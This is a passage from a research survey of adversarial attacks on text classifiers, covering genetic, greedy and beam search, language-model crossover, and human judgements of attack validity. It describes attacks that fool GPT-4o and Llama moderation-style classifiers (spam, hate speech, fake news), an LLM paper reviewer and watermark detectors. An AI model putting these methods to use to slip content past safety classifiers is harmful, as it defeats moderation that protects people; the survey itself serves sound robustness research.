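A language model can perform crossover without special training. In *Language Model Crossover*, Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues (2023) list a few parents, one per line, and let the model continue the list. Each new line is a child. This works because language models learn to predict how a text continues, and a list of similar items usually continues with another similar item. With a single parent, the same procedure is a form of mutation.

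In their simplest test, the candidates were strings of zeros and ones. The language model needed only three parents to produce valid new strings reliably, and the children resembled their parents. When the goal was a string of ten ones, 16 of 20 searches with the language model reached it, compared with all 20 with ordinary crossover and mutation. This isn't surprising, since the digits don't depend on one another and ordinary crossover can't separate digits that need to stay together.

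Their experiment with sentences is closer to an attack. Starting from three gloomy quotations, Meyerson and colleagues searched for versions that a sentiment classifier would score as positive but that stayed as close as possible to the original. They measured closeness by the distance between sentence vectors, divided the range into 30 bands, and kept the most positive sentence found in each. After 2,500 evaluations, the search had found a better set of sentences than a control that generated 2,500 variations directly from the original quotations. Repeatedly selecting good sentences and using them as parents therefore improved on what the model achieved by writing variations alone.

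When the search moved far from the original text, it often produced repetitive, unrelated text, such as "You are the best that ever happened to me!" three times in a row. Other sentences broke off in the middle. The model had only 1.4 billion parameters, so a current one would write much better English but could still drift off the subject.

This experiment was meant to change the sentiment, whereas an attack has to preserve it. Yet both searches could use the classifier's positive score as the fitness, along with the same distance measure. These measures would not distinguish a sentence that has become cheerful from one that only fools the classifier. Better writing makes this problem harder to notice, because the invalid examples no longer contain clumsy substitutions.

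### EvoPrompt: differences between texts

In *EvoPrompt*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a language model to evolve better instructions for another language model. Each candidate is an instruction, such as a request to classify a review, and its fitness is the second model's accuracy with it. They used a language model because ordinary operators change words independently, without accounting for the connections that keep a sentence coherent.

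Their genetic version selects two parents in proportion to fitness and prompts GPT-3.5 to cross them and then mutate the result. It makes as many children as there are existing candidates, then keeps the best half of the combined group. *MOPrompt* (2025) later used the same sequence, with one call to GPT-4o mini for both crossover and mutation.

The other version adapts differential evolution, a search method for lists of numbers. To improve a candidate x, differential evolution takes three others, a, b and c, and computes

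y = a + F × (b − c),

where F sets the step size. It then mixes the values of x and y, and replaces x if the mixture has higher fitness. EvoPrompt translates each operation into one on texts, shown here with invented restaurant complaints:

| With numbers | With texts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract c from b | Find where two texts differ | "The soup was cold and the bread was stale" and "The soup was cold and the bread was old" differ in "stale" and "old" |
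| Multiply by F | Rewrite the differing parts | "past its best" |
| Add the result to a | Put the rewritten parts into the best text so far | "The soup was chilly and the bread was past its best" |
| Mix with x | Mix with the text to be improved, "The soup was cold and the loaf was stale" | "The soup was chilly and the loaf was past its best" |

Only part of the arithmetic carries over to text. With a = 5, b = 4, c = 1 and F = 0.5, the formula gives 6.5, and swapping b and c gives 3.5. Swapping two texts leaves their differences the same, so the difference has no direction to reverse. Text also has no equivalent of F to make a rewrite half as large. The search still leaves alone whatever two candidates have in common, so it makes fewer changes as the candidates become more alike.

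Mutating only the differing parts seems to help. On Subj, a task that separates subjective from objective sentences, it gave an accuracy of 75.6%, compared with 69.9% when the language model could mutate everything. Both figures are averages over three runs. On a text-simplification task, the gain was much smaller, from 45.7 to 46.2 on the standard score. Using the best text so far mattered about as much on Subj, where replacing it with a random text lowered accuracy to 69.8%. Over seven classification tasks, the differential version averaged 77.1% and the genetic version 76.3%, compared with 71.1% for instructions written by people.

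The same rule could suit an adversarial attack, because all candidates descend from one text and most of what they share is the original wording. But Guo, Wang and colleagues weren't trying to preserve a text's meaning, so they could accept any instruction that raised accuracy, however far it had moved from its ancestors. Their scores are evidence that language models can drive an evolutionary search, but not that the models preserve meaning while doing so.

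### Fluency gained, control lost

Uniform crossover takes each word from one of the parents, whereas a language model can add a word that neither parent had, drop a clause or soften a complaint. For example, crossing "The employees seemed rude" with "The staff appears rude" might yield "The employees seemed a little abrupt", which is fluent but milder. No substitution set prevents such changes, and certificates based on these sets don't cover them.

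Counting changed positions also stops working once a rewrite adds or drops a word. Edit distance handles added and dropped words, but it scores a faithful paraphrase as a large change and the removal of "not" as a small one. The attack therefore has to rely on an estimate of whole-sentence similarity, the least precise of the common filters.

*From Hand-Crafted to LLM-Based Variation Operators in Metaheuristics* (Chacón Sartori, Rodríguez-Corominas and Blum, 2026) treats a language-model operator as a probability distribution over possible children that depends on the instructions and parents in the prompt. This distribution can be much broader than that of a conventional mutation. Temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's word choices, plays a role similar to a mutation rate. But a low temperature doesn't ensure that the child stays close to the original, because the model's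 most probable rewrite may change much of the text.

Chacón Sartori and colleagues therefore recommend checking each output before the search uses it, allowing a limited number of repairs, and rejecting what still fails. A high rejection rate suggests that the prompt isn't steering the model toward usable candidates. This checking is harder for an attack on text, because a program can check whether a list has ten items or a piece of code runs, but not whether a text is valid.

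The number of language model calls is another limit. A population of 60 over 20 generations needs about 1,200 calls for one text, even if each call produces a finished child. Ordinary crossover takes almost no computation, so an attacker who uses a language model has reason to keep the population small or not use a population at all.

### Tests on text classifiers

Most attacks that use language models don't keep a population of candidate texts. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) presents two attacks that rewrite a single text for up to eight rounds, using only the label that the victim model returns. In the simpler attack, a language model rewrites the text based on whether its last attempt fooled the victim and was similar enough to the original. The fuller attack adds a model that explains the victim's answer and another that turns the explanation into instructions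 for the next rewrite. Both attacks use feedback to guide mutation, but they have no crossover because there is only one text to work from.

The victims were GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, which are much larger than the classifiers in most of the earlier experiments. The success rates against GPT-4o were:

| Task | Fuller attack | Simpler attack | PromptAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message spam | 51.5% | 25.3% | 1.0% |
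| Hate speech | 96.8% | 92.0% | 0% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0% |
| Fake news | 65.5% | 63.1% | 1.2% |

PromptAttack also uses a language model, but it makes preset kinds of change, such as typing errors, synonyms and paraphrases, without using the victim model's outputs to guide them. Sultana and colleagues conclude that modern models resist small, unguided changes. That can't be true of word substitution in general, because the hard-label attack LBA often fooled a GPT-4o model by substituting words. The comparison by Sultana and colleagues does suggest that feedback matters more than the ability to paraphrase.

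The fuller attack cost $0.07 per text on GPT-4o, and the simpler one cost $0.015. The fuller attack had twice the success rate on text-message spam but nearly the same rate on the other tasks.

The Llama results show how a bad similarity check can inflate an attack's success rate. On text-message spam, the simpler attack appeared to beat the fuller one, with a success rate of 74.0% against 63.5%. When Sultana and colleagues read the texts, they found that many from the simpler attack were short fragments of the original message, which the Llama-based checker had still rated as highly similar. A message that has lost its advertisement may no longer be spam, so the victim model could be right to classify it as legitimate. They recommend GPT-4o as the checker because its similarity ratings are better, though they are still estimates.

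*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) describes a similar attack on a classifier that judges whether statements are truthful. Three language models and a group of people each tried to change the classifier's answer by paraphrasing statements. The language models had ten attempts per statement, and each prompt included the earlier attempts and the classifier's feedback. This history resembles a small population, since the model can reuse parts of several earlier versions. But it doesn't have to, and the design has no separate crossover step whose effect could be measured.

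Other recent work uses genetic algorithms for different tasks. *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing* (2025) searches for the groups of text transformations that best expose a language model's errors in sentiment analysis and summarisation. Crossover therefore combines groups of transformations rather than sentences, so it can't break a sentence directly. In *The Mark Fades*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues evolve the texts themselves, using a language model's word probabilities to guide mutation. They attack detectors that look for a watermark, a statistical pattern that identifies machine-written text, and report success rates above 90%. Researchers have also used evolutionary search with language-model operators to test the safeguards of chat models, as in *ToxSearch* (2025).

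An attack can recover some control by using the language model only for suggestions. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) splits each rephrasing into small edits, so the attack can accept only some of them. If a model turns "The staff seemed rude and the soup was cold" into "The employees came across as rude and the soup was lukewarm", the attack could keep the first edit and leave out the second because it weakens the complaint. The method achieved the best results to date on BODEGA, a benchmark for attacks on misinformation classifiers. Larger modern victim models weren't necessarily more robust.

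A genetic algorithm could also recombine separate edits, much as GAversary recombines its lists of changes, but with whole phrases in place of single words. Each edit would come from a fluent sentence, though two edits from different sentences could still clash. The attack in *Advancing text adversarial example generation using large language models* instead accepts a full paraphrase first, then adds synonyms, misspellings or neutral words around the words that most affect the prediction. This gives it more ways to fool a classifier, but it makes every later change to a text that may already have moved away from the original.

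## Success rates under equal conditions

GAversary lowered accuracy more than the other attacks but had fewer constraints, so the comparison by Singh and colleagues can't show which search method is better. Many comparisons of text attacks have this problem. Researchers often introduce a new search method together with a new source of substitutes or new filters, then compare the whole attack with older ones. Yoo and colleagues give two examples. The TextFooler paper compares its attack with the 2018 genetic attack, although TextFooler filters texts by sentence similarity and the genetic attack uses a language model. A 2019 paper calls its attack based on random sampling superior to the genetic attack, although the sampling attack had no constraint to preserve meaning.

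### One search space for every method

Yoo and colleagues kept the search space fixed and varied only the search. Every method ran in TextAttack with the same substitutes and constraints, could change each word at most once, and had no query limit. They repeated the comparison in three search spaces, all of which required matching parts of speech:

- substitutes from counter-fitted vectors, with a cosine of at least 0.9 to the original word and a BERTScore of at least 0.9 for the whole text;
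- substitutes from HowNet, with the same BERTScore limit;
- substitutes from WordNet, with a Universal Sentence Encoder similarity of at least 0.9.

BERTScore compares two texts word by word, using the vectors BERT computes for each word in context. The 15 settings used BERT as the victim model on Yelp, MR and SNLI, and an LSTM on Yelp and MR.

The genetic and swarm attacks competed with simpler methods, including greedy search and beam search. For a text with ten replaceable words and three substitutes for each, full greedy search tries all 30 single changes and keeps the best. It then tries the 27 changes still available, and continues until it fools the model. Going through all ten words takes 165 queries. Beam search works the same way but keeps several texts per round. With a width of 8, it keeps the eight best texts after the first round and tries up to 8 × 27 = 216 texts in the second.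 It can therefore still find a successful attack when the best first change doesn't lead to one.

Greedy search by word importance needs fewer queries. It first deletes each word in turn to see how much the model's score changes, which takes ten queries. It then replaces each word with its best substitute, starting with the most influential word. This takes at most 40 queries for the whole text. The number of queries grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas for full greedy and beam search it grows with the square of the length.

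### The words matter more than the search

The genetic attack's success rate ranged from 20.0% to 98.3% across the 15 settings. The rates against BERT, in percent, show where most of that variation came from:

| Dataset | Search | Word vectors | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Genetic | 37.6 | 62.1 | 89.3 |
| | Beam, width 8 | 42.7 | 67.3 | 95.6 |
| MR | Genetic | 21.8 | 65.6 | 80.0 |
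| | Beam, width 8 | 21.8 | 65.8 | 81.2 |
| SNLI | Genetic | 20.0 | 52.2 | 89.0 |
| | Beam, width 8 | 20.1 | 52.6 | 89.4 |

Taking substitute words from HowNet instead of word vectors raised the genetic attack's success rate by 52 to 69 percentage points, while replacing the genetic algorithm with beam search raised it by at most 6 points. If a new attack changes both the source of substitute words and the search algorithm, nearly all of its improvement could therefore come from the substitute words.

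Beam search of width 8 was still the better method overall. The genetic attack used more queries in 11 of the 15 settings and had a higher success rate in only one, the LSTM on MR with word vectors. In that setting it succeeded on 39.0% of texts and beam search on 38.6%, a difference of two texts out of 500.

The methods differed more on the long Yelp reviews. These are the results for BERT with word vectors. The last column covers only texts on which every method succeeded:

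| Search | Success rate | Queries per success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, random word order | 29.9% | 61 | 8.2% |
| Greedy, by importance | 33.7% | 189 | 6.9% |
| Full greedy | 39.5% | 810 | 3.4% |
| Genetic | 37.6% | 5,098 | 5.1% |
| Beam, width 8 | 42.7% | 5,546 | 3.2% |
| Swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 | 6.6% |

The genetic attack probably did poorly here because each child changes only one randomly chosen word and the search stops after 20 generations. Beam search considers every word in every round and has no such limit. Beam search also changed fewer words, although Alzantot and colleagues had expected a population-based search to find examples with few modifications. The genetic attack's fitness depends only on the model's score, so it does not directly favour small changes.

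In the comparison by Yoo and colleagues, the genetic attack had a higher success rate than full greedy search in 10 of the 15 settings and a lower one in the other five, all on Yelp. Where it did better, it used roughly 3 to 15 times as many queries. Yoo and colleagues conclude that the genetic attack often does worse than simple greedy methods, but their success rates support this only for Yelp.

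Swarm search had the highest success rate in all six settings on Yelp. Averaged over all 15 settings, it beat beam search by only 1.2 points. Yoo and colleagues calculate that it needed about six times as many queries as beam search, even with one extreme case excluded. They recommend beam search for short texts and greedy search by word importance for long ones, unless the attacker can make unlimited queries.

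A query limit changes the ranking. On Yelp and MR, greedy search by importance led at low limits, but full greedy and beam search overtook it as the limit rose. Both population methods lagged behind. Yu and colleagues allowed 2,000 queries per text, and in their tests the swarm attack beat the 2018 genetic attack in 11 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. The four exceptions were all on IMDB and Yahoo! Answers. These datasets have long texts, so a swarm that queries the model about every word can run out of queries after very few rounds.

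#### When there is little to search

Many of the small differences in Yoo's results arise because the search space contains very few substitutions. In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) counted each word's neighbours in the counter-fitted vectors at a cosine of 0.9 or more. The average is 0.72 neighbours across all words and 2.63 across words with at least one. BERTScore and the part-of-speech check then remove some of these neighbours.

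With so few options, choosing at random works almost as well as searching. Berger and colleagues went through the text repeatedly, trying random substitutes and keeping those that helped the attack. This method succeeded against BERT on 17.3% of MR texts and 18.7% of SNLI items, compared with 21.8% and 20.1% for beam search.

Removing the constraints also made it hard to compare search methods by success rate, because nearly every attack succeeded. On MR, the genetic attack reached 99.6% with an average of 2,579 queries. The random method reached 98.7% with an average of 16, but it changed 37.5% of the words, compared with 10.3% for the genetic attack. Berger and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks can't properly test search methods. That seems right for success rates on short texts, but the number of changed words still distinguishes good searches from bad ones.

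### Why a population beat greedy search in 2018

In the 2018 experiment by Alzantot and colleagues, the genetic attack beat repeated Perturb on film reviews by 45 percentage points. This doesn't contradict the later results, because repeated Perturb picks the word to replace at random, whereas full greedy search chooses both the best word to replace and the best substitute.

Suppose a review has 50 replaceable words, the model's output depends mainly on five of them, and the attacker may change 20. Replacing 20 words at random changes two of the five on average. Full greedy search with four substitutes per word finds the most influential word in its first round of 200 queries and can replace all five within 960 queries. The genetic attack also picks words at random, but it makes 60 separate picks for its first population. If every word is equally likely, each of the five has a 70% chance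 of being picked at least once. Selection can then favour the candidates in which those words were replaced.

A population therefore compensates for choosing words without checking their importance, a problem full greedy search doesn't have. Yoo's results fit this explanation. The genetic attack beat random-order greedy search, the method closest to repeated Perturb, in all 15 settings, by 2 to 31 points. The 2018 gap was wider, probably in part because that experiment capped the number of changes, so every change to an unimportant word used up part of the allowance.

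### Does each change add less than the last?

Yoo and colleagues suggest that greedy and beam search also succeed because attacking text may be approximately submodular, at least for transformer models such as BERT. A function is submodular if adding an item to a small set always helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. In an attack, the items are the words the attacker may change. If replacing "boring" alone raises the wrong label's score by 0.10, then in a submodular attack, replacing it after "flat" has changed raises the score by at most 0.10.

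In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) used this property to prove that greedy search achieves at least 63% of the best possible increase in the score. If the function is submodular, then at every step some change in the best set of m changes closes at least 1/m of the gap between the current score and the score that set would reach. Greedy search picks a change that does at least as well. After m steps, at most (1 − 1/m)^m of the original gap remains, which is never more than 1/e, or 37%. Without such an assumption, finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

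The guarantee doesn't ensure that the attack succeeds. If the wrong label starts at 0.20 and the best four changes would raise it to 0.60, greedy search is guaranteed to reach only 0.45, which isn't enough to fool a model with two labels.

The proof also covers only two very simple models. The first is a convolutional network with non-overlapping windows, no negative final weights and no softmax layer, and the attacker may use only substitutes that raise the output of every filter. The second is a recurrent network that passes a single number from word to word, with positive weights and an activation function that rises ever more slowly. Neither result applies to BERT or an ordinary LSTM. The theorem also assumes the best combination of substitutes for every set of words, whereas practical greedy search keeps each substitute it chooses, even if a later choice makes a different one better.

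There is evidence that real models are not always submodular. In Yoo's tests on BERT and Yelp with WordNet, swarm search succeeded on 74.9% of reviews and full greedy search on 63.2%, so greedy search missed many texts that could fool the model. Lei and colleagues also tested an attack that used gradients to choose up to five words and considered them together. Against a convolutional network, it succeeded on 45.4% of news articles, compared with 28.4% for greedy search changing one word at a time. They attribute part of the gain to random noise in that network, which can hide the effect of a single replacement.

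Greedy search may miss two changes that do little separately but fool the model together. Crossover could combine them, but only if selection keeps both in the population until then, which is unlikely if neither raises fitness.

### The missing test of crossover

The direct way to measure crossover's effect would be to run the same genetic attack twice, once normally and once with each child copied from a single parent before mutation, keeping the substitutes, selection and number of queries the same. None of the main studies of genetic attacks on text reports this experiment. Maheshwary and colleagues removed the whole genetic stage, and Yu and colleagues only swapped one kind of crossover for another.

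Beam search offers indirect evidence about crossover because it works much like a genetic algorithm without it, keeping several good texts and extending them with further changes. Its strong results show that an attack can succeed without mixing parents. They don't rule out a benefit from crossover, because beam search also tries every word, whereas the genetic attack picks one at random.

### Changing an explanation instead of a label

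A genetic algorithm did better against greedy search on a related problem. Burger and Walter (2025), in *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, attacked LIME, a program that explains a classifier's output by listing the words that influenced it most. LimeAttack uses LIME's method to find important words. Burger and Walter's attack tries to change LIME's list as much as possible without changing the classifier's label.

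The two datasets were tweets averaging 11 words and descriptions of medical symptoms averaging 29. Nine measures of the similarity between two explanations, each with four thresholds, gave 72 comparisons across the datasets. The genetic search had the higher success rate in 40 and greedy search in 14, with 18 ties. The largest gap was on the symptom descriptions, where under one measure the genetic search succeeded on 45% of texts and greedy search on 9%.

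The genetic search took about 3.5 times as long per text as greedy search, even with only ten candidates and ten generations, and Burger and Walter didn't give greedy search the same amount of time. They also tested only about 20 texts per dataset. For the tweets, most of the reported rates are multiples of 1/17 for the genetic search and 1/20 for greedy search, so the two may not have run on the same texts.

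The greedy method was at a disadvantage here because it ordered the words by their effect on the classifier's output, while the aim was to change LIME's explanation. The genetic search didn't depend on that order and measured its progress by the explanation itself.

### Language models as classifiers

Recent experiments use word substitution to attack language models prompted to classify text. Commercial models often return only their answer, so a score-based genetic attack has no fitness value to use. In *Confidence Elicitation*, Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) obtained a score by asking the model how confident it was. The model makes several guesses at the label and rates its confidence in each from "lowest" to "highest". The attack converts these ratings into points, adds them up for each label, and uses the current label's share of the total as its score.

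The attack then tries synonyms for up to five randomly chosen words and keeps the changes that lower the score. The table compares its success rates, in percent, with those of two attacks that use only the label. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning.

| Model and task | Accuracy before attack | Confidence attack | SSPAttack | TextHoaxer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
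| Llama-3-8B, SST-2 | 90.6 | 19.7 | 9.7 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, AG News | 61.6 | 30.7 | 26.7 | 19.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, StrategyQA | 60.2 | 45.7 | 29.7 | 24.7 |
| Mistral-7B, SST-2 | 87.9 | 17.9 | 14.1 | 16.1 |
| Mistral-7B, AG News | 66.0 | 38.3 | 20.0 | 26.4 |
| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | 59.9 | 39.3 | 31.0 | 26.2 |

The attack succeeded most often on StrategyQA, where the models did little better than guessing before the attack, so their correct answers were probably easy to overturn. On SST-2, where both models were accurate, it failed on about four sentences in five. Letting it change more words and try more synonyms raised its success rate.

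Query counts are misleading in this comparison. On SST-2 with Llama, a successful confidence attack took 26 queries on average and TextHoaxer took 171. But each query in the confidence attack requires up to 20 guesses and their ratings, and the whole test took 17.5 hours, against 6.5 for TextHoaxer. Formento and colleagues believe elicited confidence would work with any search method. A genetic algorithm could use it as fitness, but they tested it only with greedy search.

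Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, did include a genetic algorithm, the hard-label attack of 2020. They gave it and seven other attacks 100 queries per text. Their own attack looks for a small group of words that keeps the label stable when other words are masked, then replaces the words in that group. In "shaping one great character interaction throughline", the group was "great" and "character". The success rates, in percent, were:

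| Victim model | Attack | Yelp | MR | SST-2 | Yahoo! Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Genetic | 6.4 | 36.6 | 17.8 | 35.0 |
| | PivotAttack | 9.7 | 47.5 | 30.6 | 39.7 |
| Gemma 3, prompted | Genetic | 23.3 | 52.6 | 49.2 | 83.1 |
| | PivotAttack | 39.8 | 62.2 | 54.6 | 88.7 |
| Qwen2.5, prompted | Genetic | 13.9 | 35.9 | 37.0 | 82.7 |
| | PivotAttack | 16.1 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 93.5 |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | Genetic | 3.6 | 24.5 | 26.8 | 41.1 |
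| | PivotAttack | 3.9 | 32.1 | 29.6 | 46.2 |

The very high success rates on Yahoo! Answers come from models that could barely do the task. Prompted Gemma chose the correct topic out of ten for 19.6% of questions, and prompted Qwen did so for 23.7%. Fine-tuning (further training on the task) raised Qwen's accuracy to 64.0% and roughly halved the attacks' success rates. It also made Qwen harder to fool on the other datasets. These models have only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so we can't infer from these results how a leading model of 2026 would do.

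Liang and colleagues limited every attack to 100 queries, but the attacks drew on different substitute words. Most took them from word vectors, while one of the eight, VIWHard, used a language model. The limit also leaves few queries for the genetic algorithm. On a 133-word Yelp review, finding a first adversarial text and trying to restore each changed word can use about 80 queries before the first generation begins.

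## Grammar and meaning as people judge them

To find out how many of an attack's successes are really adversarial examples, researchers ask readers four different questions, which papers often merge:

- Label: would a person still give the text its original label?
- Meaning: does the text still mean the same thing?
- Grammar: is the text free of new errors?
- Notice: would a reader fail to notice the alteration?

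An attack might turn "The waiter was slow and the soup was cold" into "The waiter were sluggish and the broth was poisonous". The review is still negative, so its correct label is unchanged. But the complaint has changed from cold soup to poisonous soup, the first verb no longer agrees with its noun, and most readers would suspect that the sentence had been altered.

Conversely, a word substitution can keep the meaning but change the correct label. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) describe a hypothetical classifier that separates Modern English from Early Modern English, for which replacing "why" with "wherefore" has this effect. Images rarely need separate tests, because a picture that looks the same as the original almost always keeps its label and is still a normal picture. In text, *Elephant in the Room* notes that changing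 "good" to "tolerable" leaves a sentence that looks much the same but can reverse its sentiment.

### The 2018 attack and TextFooler re-examined

Morris and colleagues tested two attacks that had reported high success rates, the 2018 genetic attack against an LSTM on IMDB and TextFooler against BERT on IMDB, Yelp and MR. For each combination they picked 100 successful texts at random and collected ten answers per text on Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork site. The workers saw both versions side by side with the differences highlighted and rated their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). An average of 4 counted as a pass.

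| | 2018 genetic attack | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating for meaning | 2.70 | 3.28 |
| Texts with more grammatical errors than the original | 32% | 50% |
| Judgements of altered texts as "computer-altered" | not tested | 57% |

The grammar figures come from LanguageTool, which checked all the successful texts. People rarely make some of these errors, such as putting "a" before a plural ("a grates, lanky flick"), which rose from 20 to 294 cases across 3,115 texts from both attacks. The last row covers only MR, where the judges also called 19% of the unaltered texts computer-altered.

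The rating of 2.70 is compatible with the 92.3% label agreement in the 2018 user study, because a review can lose much of its meaning and still be negative. The wording of the question also affects ratings. Morris and colleagues warn that people asked whether two texts are "similar" tend to agree if most of the words match. Highlighting the changes probably lowers ratings.

They then looked for filter settings that matched people's judgements. Workers rated pairs of words at different cosine similarities, and then whole texts at different sentence similarities. The results suggested minimums of 0.9 for words, where TextFooler had used 0.5, and 0.98 for sentences. Morris and colleagues added both limits and a LanguageTool check to TextFooler. Its success rates against BERT, in percent, fell sharply (MNLI is an entailment dataset like SNLI, but with sentences from a wider range of genres):

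| TextFooler | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original constraints | 85.0 | 93.2 | 86.6 | 94.5 | 95.1 |
| Stricter constraints | 13.9 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 7.2 | 14.8 |

These figures are for TextFooler. Morris and colleagues didn't rerun the 2018 attack with its own filters tightened, but they tested its genetic search in both versions of TextFooler on MR. Moving to the strict version cut the success rate from 95.0% to 12.0% with the genetic search, and from 91.1% to 10.6% with TextFooler's own greedy search. The word limit reduced success the most. Without it, the strict version of TextFooler succeeded on 52.9% of MR texts, compared with 28.7% without the sentence limit and 11.6% without the grammar check.

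Meaning ratings under the strict limits averaged 3.94 to 4.18, so some attacks pass the filters. But the strict success rates aren't a reliable count of valid attacks. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) object in *BERT is Robust!* that limits set where people agree on average also reject many good substitutes that score below them. The strict version can also let errors through, because LanguageTool misses many of them.

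### Later studies with readers

The largest independent study is by Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* They recruited 378 adults to judge texts of up to 50 words from nine attacks on IMDB, MR and Yelp classifiers. Each participant first read five altered and five unaltered texts in random order, labelled their sentiment, and said whether a person had written each text or a computer had altered it. Later, they compared four more altered texts with the originals and rated how well each kept the original meaning, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes").

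| Texts | Original label | Suspected | New errors | Meaning (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% | 21.4% | – | – |
| Genetic, Jia's version | 84.2% | 46.5% | 34.5% | 2.67 |
| Genetic, repeated replacement | 87.5% | 59.1% | 47.0% | 2.58 |
| Swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% | 39.1% | 1.99 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 50.5% | 2.47 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 29.0% | 1.70 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 40.6% | 2.11 |

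The two genetic attacks did not differ significantly from unaltered text on labels, but they did much worse on the other tests. BAE introduced few grammatical errors but often changed the sentiment, as expected from an attack that picks words to fit the context.

The comparison favours the genetic attacks somewhat. Dyrmishi and colleagues chose texts evenly across modification rates up to 40%, but only up to 20% for the two genetic attacks, which don't change more of a text than that. Participants were more suspicious of texts with more changes, and those texts kept less of their meaning, though label accuracy didn't depend on the number of changes. Because the sampling was even, the figures also don't describe an attack's typical output. Participants knew that some texts had been altered, so they were probably more suspicious than ordinary readers.

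Dyrmishi and colleagues seem to be wrong to conclude that people were less suspicious of texts in which they saw grammatical errors. The questionnaire asked whether a text respects grammar rules, and the analysis appears to have counted "yes" as an error. That mistake would also explain why BERT-Attack, which like BAE takes its substitute words from BERT, has the most new errors of the nine attacks in the side-by-side comparison but the fewest when people read its texts alone. If the answers were reversed, grammar does matter to readers, since participants suspected 73% of the texts they found ungrammatical and 45% of those they found correct.

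Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, used longer texts. They attacked RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 170 IMDB reviews, and had 120 people rate sentiment and another 120 rate naturalness. The original sentiment survived in 86% of successful texts from Jia's version of the genetic attack, 82% from swarm search and 93% from TextFooler. These percentages leave out texts whose average rating was exactly neutral, which may inflate all three. Swarm search probably did better here than in the 2023 study because it changed only about 5% of the words, so a long review still had plenty of other evidence of its sentiment.

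Mozes and colleagues also had 43 people attack the same model by hand, replacing single words and seeing the model's response after each attempt. The people fooled it on 49% of the reviews, compared with 38% for the genetic attack, and their valid successes took about 11 queries instead of about 3,560. But valid word substitutions are evidently hard for people to find too, since only 58% of their successes kept the original sentiment, which the instructions required.

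The harshest estimate comes from Hauser and colleagues, who had crowd workers judge single substitutions from four attacks, none of them genetic. For 24% of TextFooler's substitutions, the workers at least somewhat agreed that the substitution kept the meaning of the surrounding words. If an attack makes n changes and each is acceptable with probability 0.24, all are acceptable with probability 0.24^n, or 0.3% for four changes. Averaging over the actual numbers of changes, Hauser and colleagues estimate that 96% to 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve meaning.

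This calculation assumes that good and bad substitutions are spread independently across texts. If they cluster, more texts will have only good ones. In the extreme case where each text's substitutions are all good or all bad, 24% of the texts would pass. Hauser and colleagues argue that their method is generous in other ways, for example because several acceptable changes may together alter the meaning. The estimate is about meaning, so it doesn't imply that the correct label changed for 96% of the texts.

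Word substitutions are harder to notice in long documents. In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed 31 graduate students pairs of scientific papers, with one of each pair altered to get a better score from a language model acting as reviewer. When TextFooler had made the changes, 45% of the answers were "can't distinguish", and 63% of the rest were right. For BERT-Attack, 72% were "can't distinguish", and 50% of the rest were right, which is no better than guessing. When the students were told that a paper had been altered, they found the altered paragraph 26% of the time for TextFooler and 8% for BERT-Attack.

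Rewriting whole statements may avoid the problem of odd words. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025), 244 people judged how realistic statements were, given a summary of the events described. They found the rewritten statements as realistic as the originals. However, a statement can fit a summary and still differ in detail from the original.

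### How automatic checks fail

Grammar checkers look for known patterns of error, so they don't flag an absurd word in a grammatical sentence, such as "gargantuan character interaction" for "great character interaction". They also miss plain errors. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) changed an average of 4.37 verbs to a wrong form in each of 1,039 news texts in which LanguageTool had found no errors. LanguageTool then found an average of 0.97 errors per text. In the 2023 study, it flagged 17.7% of the altered texts, while people saw new errors in 40.6%.

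Word similarity has a different weakness. Chiang and Lee confirmed that counter-fitted vectors separate synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly, but the vectors often place other forms of a word closer to it than its true synonyms. Raising the similarity limit to 0.9 therefore favours changes such as "film" to "films". Chiang and Lee found that the strict version of TextFooler often made ungrammatical changes of this kind, which LanguageTool failed to catch.

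The vectors also don't show which sense of a word the sentence uses. Chiang and Lee found that a word's 30 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted vectors included, on average, only 0.22 synonyms for the right sense and 1.01 for other senses. They counted only synonyms listed in WordNet, so they probably missed some good substitutes.

Sentence-similarity scores depend heavily on how many words two texts share. The Universal Sentence Encoder gave nearly the same similarity whether Chiang and Lee replaced words with antonyms or synonyms. Even when they replaced up to ten words with random common ones, the average similarity stayed around 0.80 or higher, while attacks often use a filter that accepts anything above about 0.85. An attack can exploit the filter's mistakes as it searches for texts that pass, so *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) proposes attacking the filters directly to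 measure how reliable they are.

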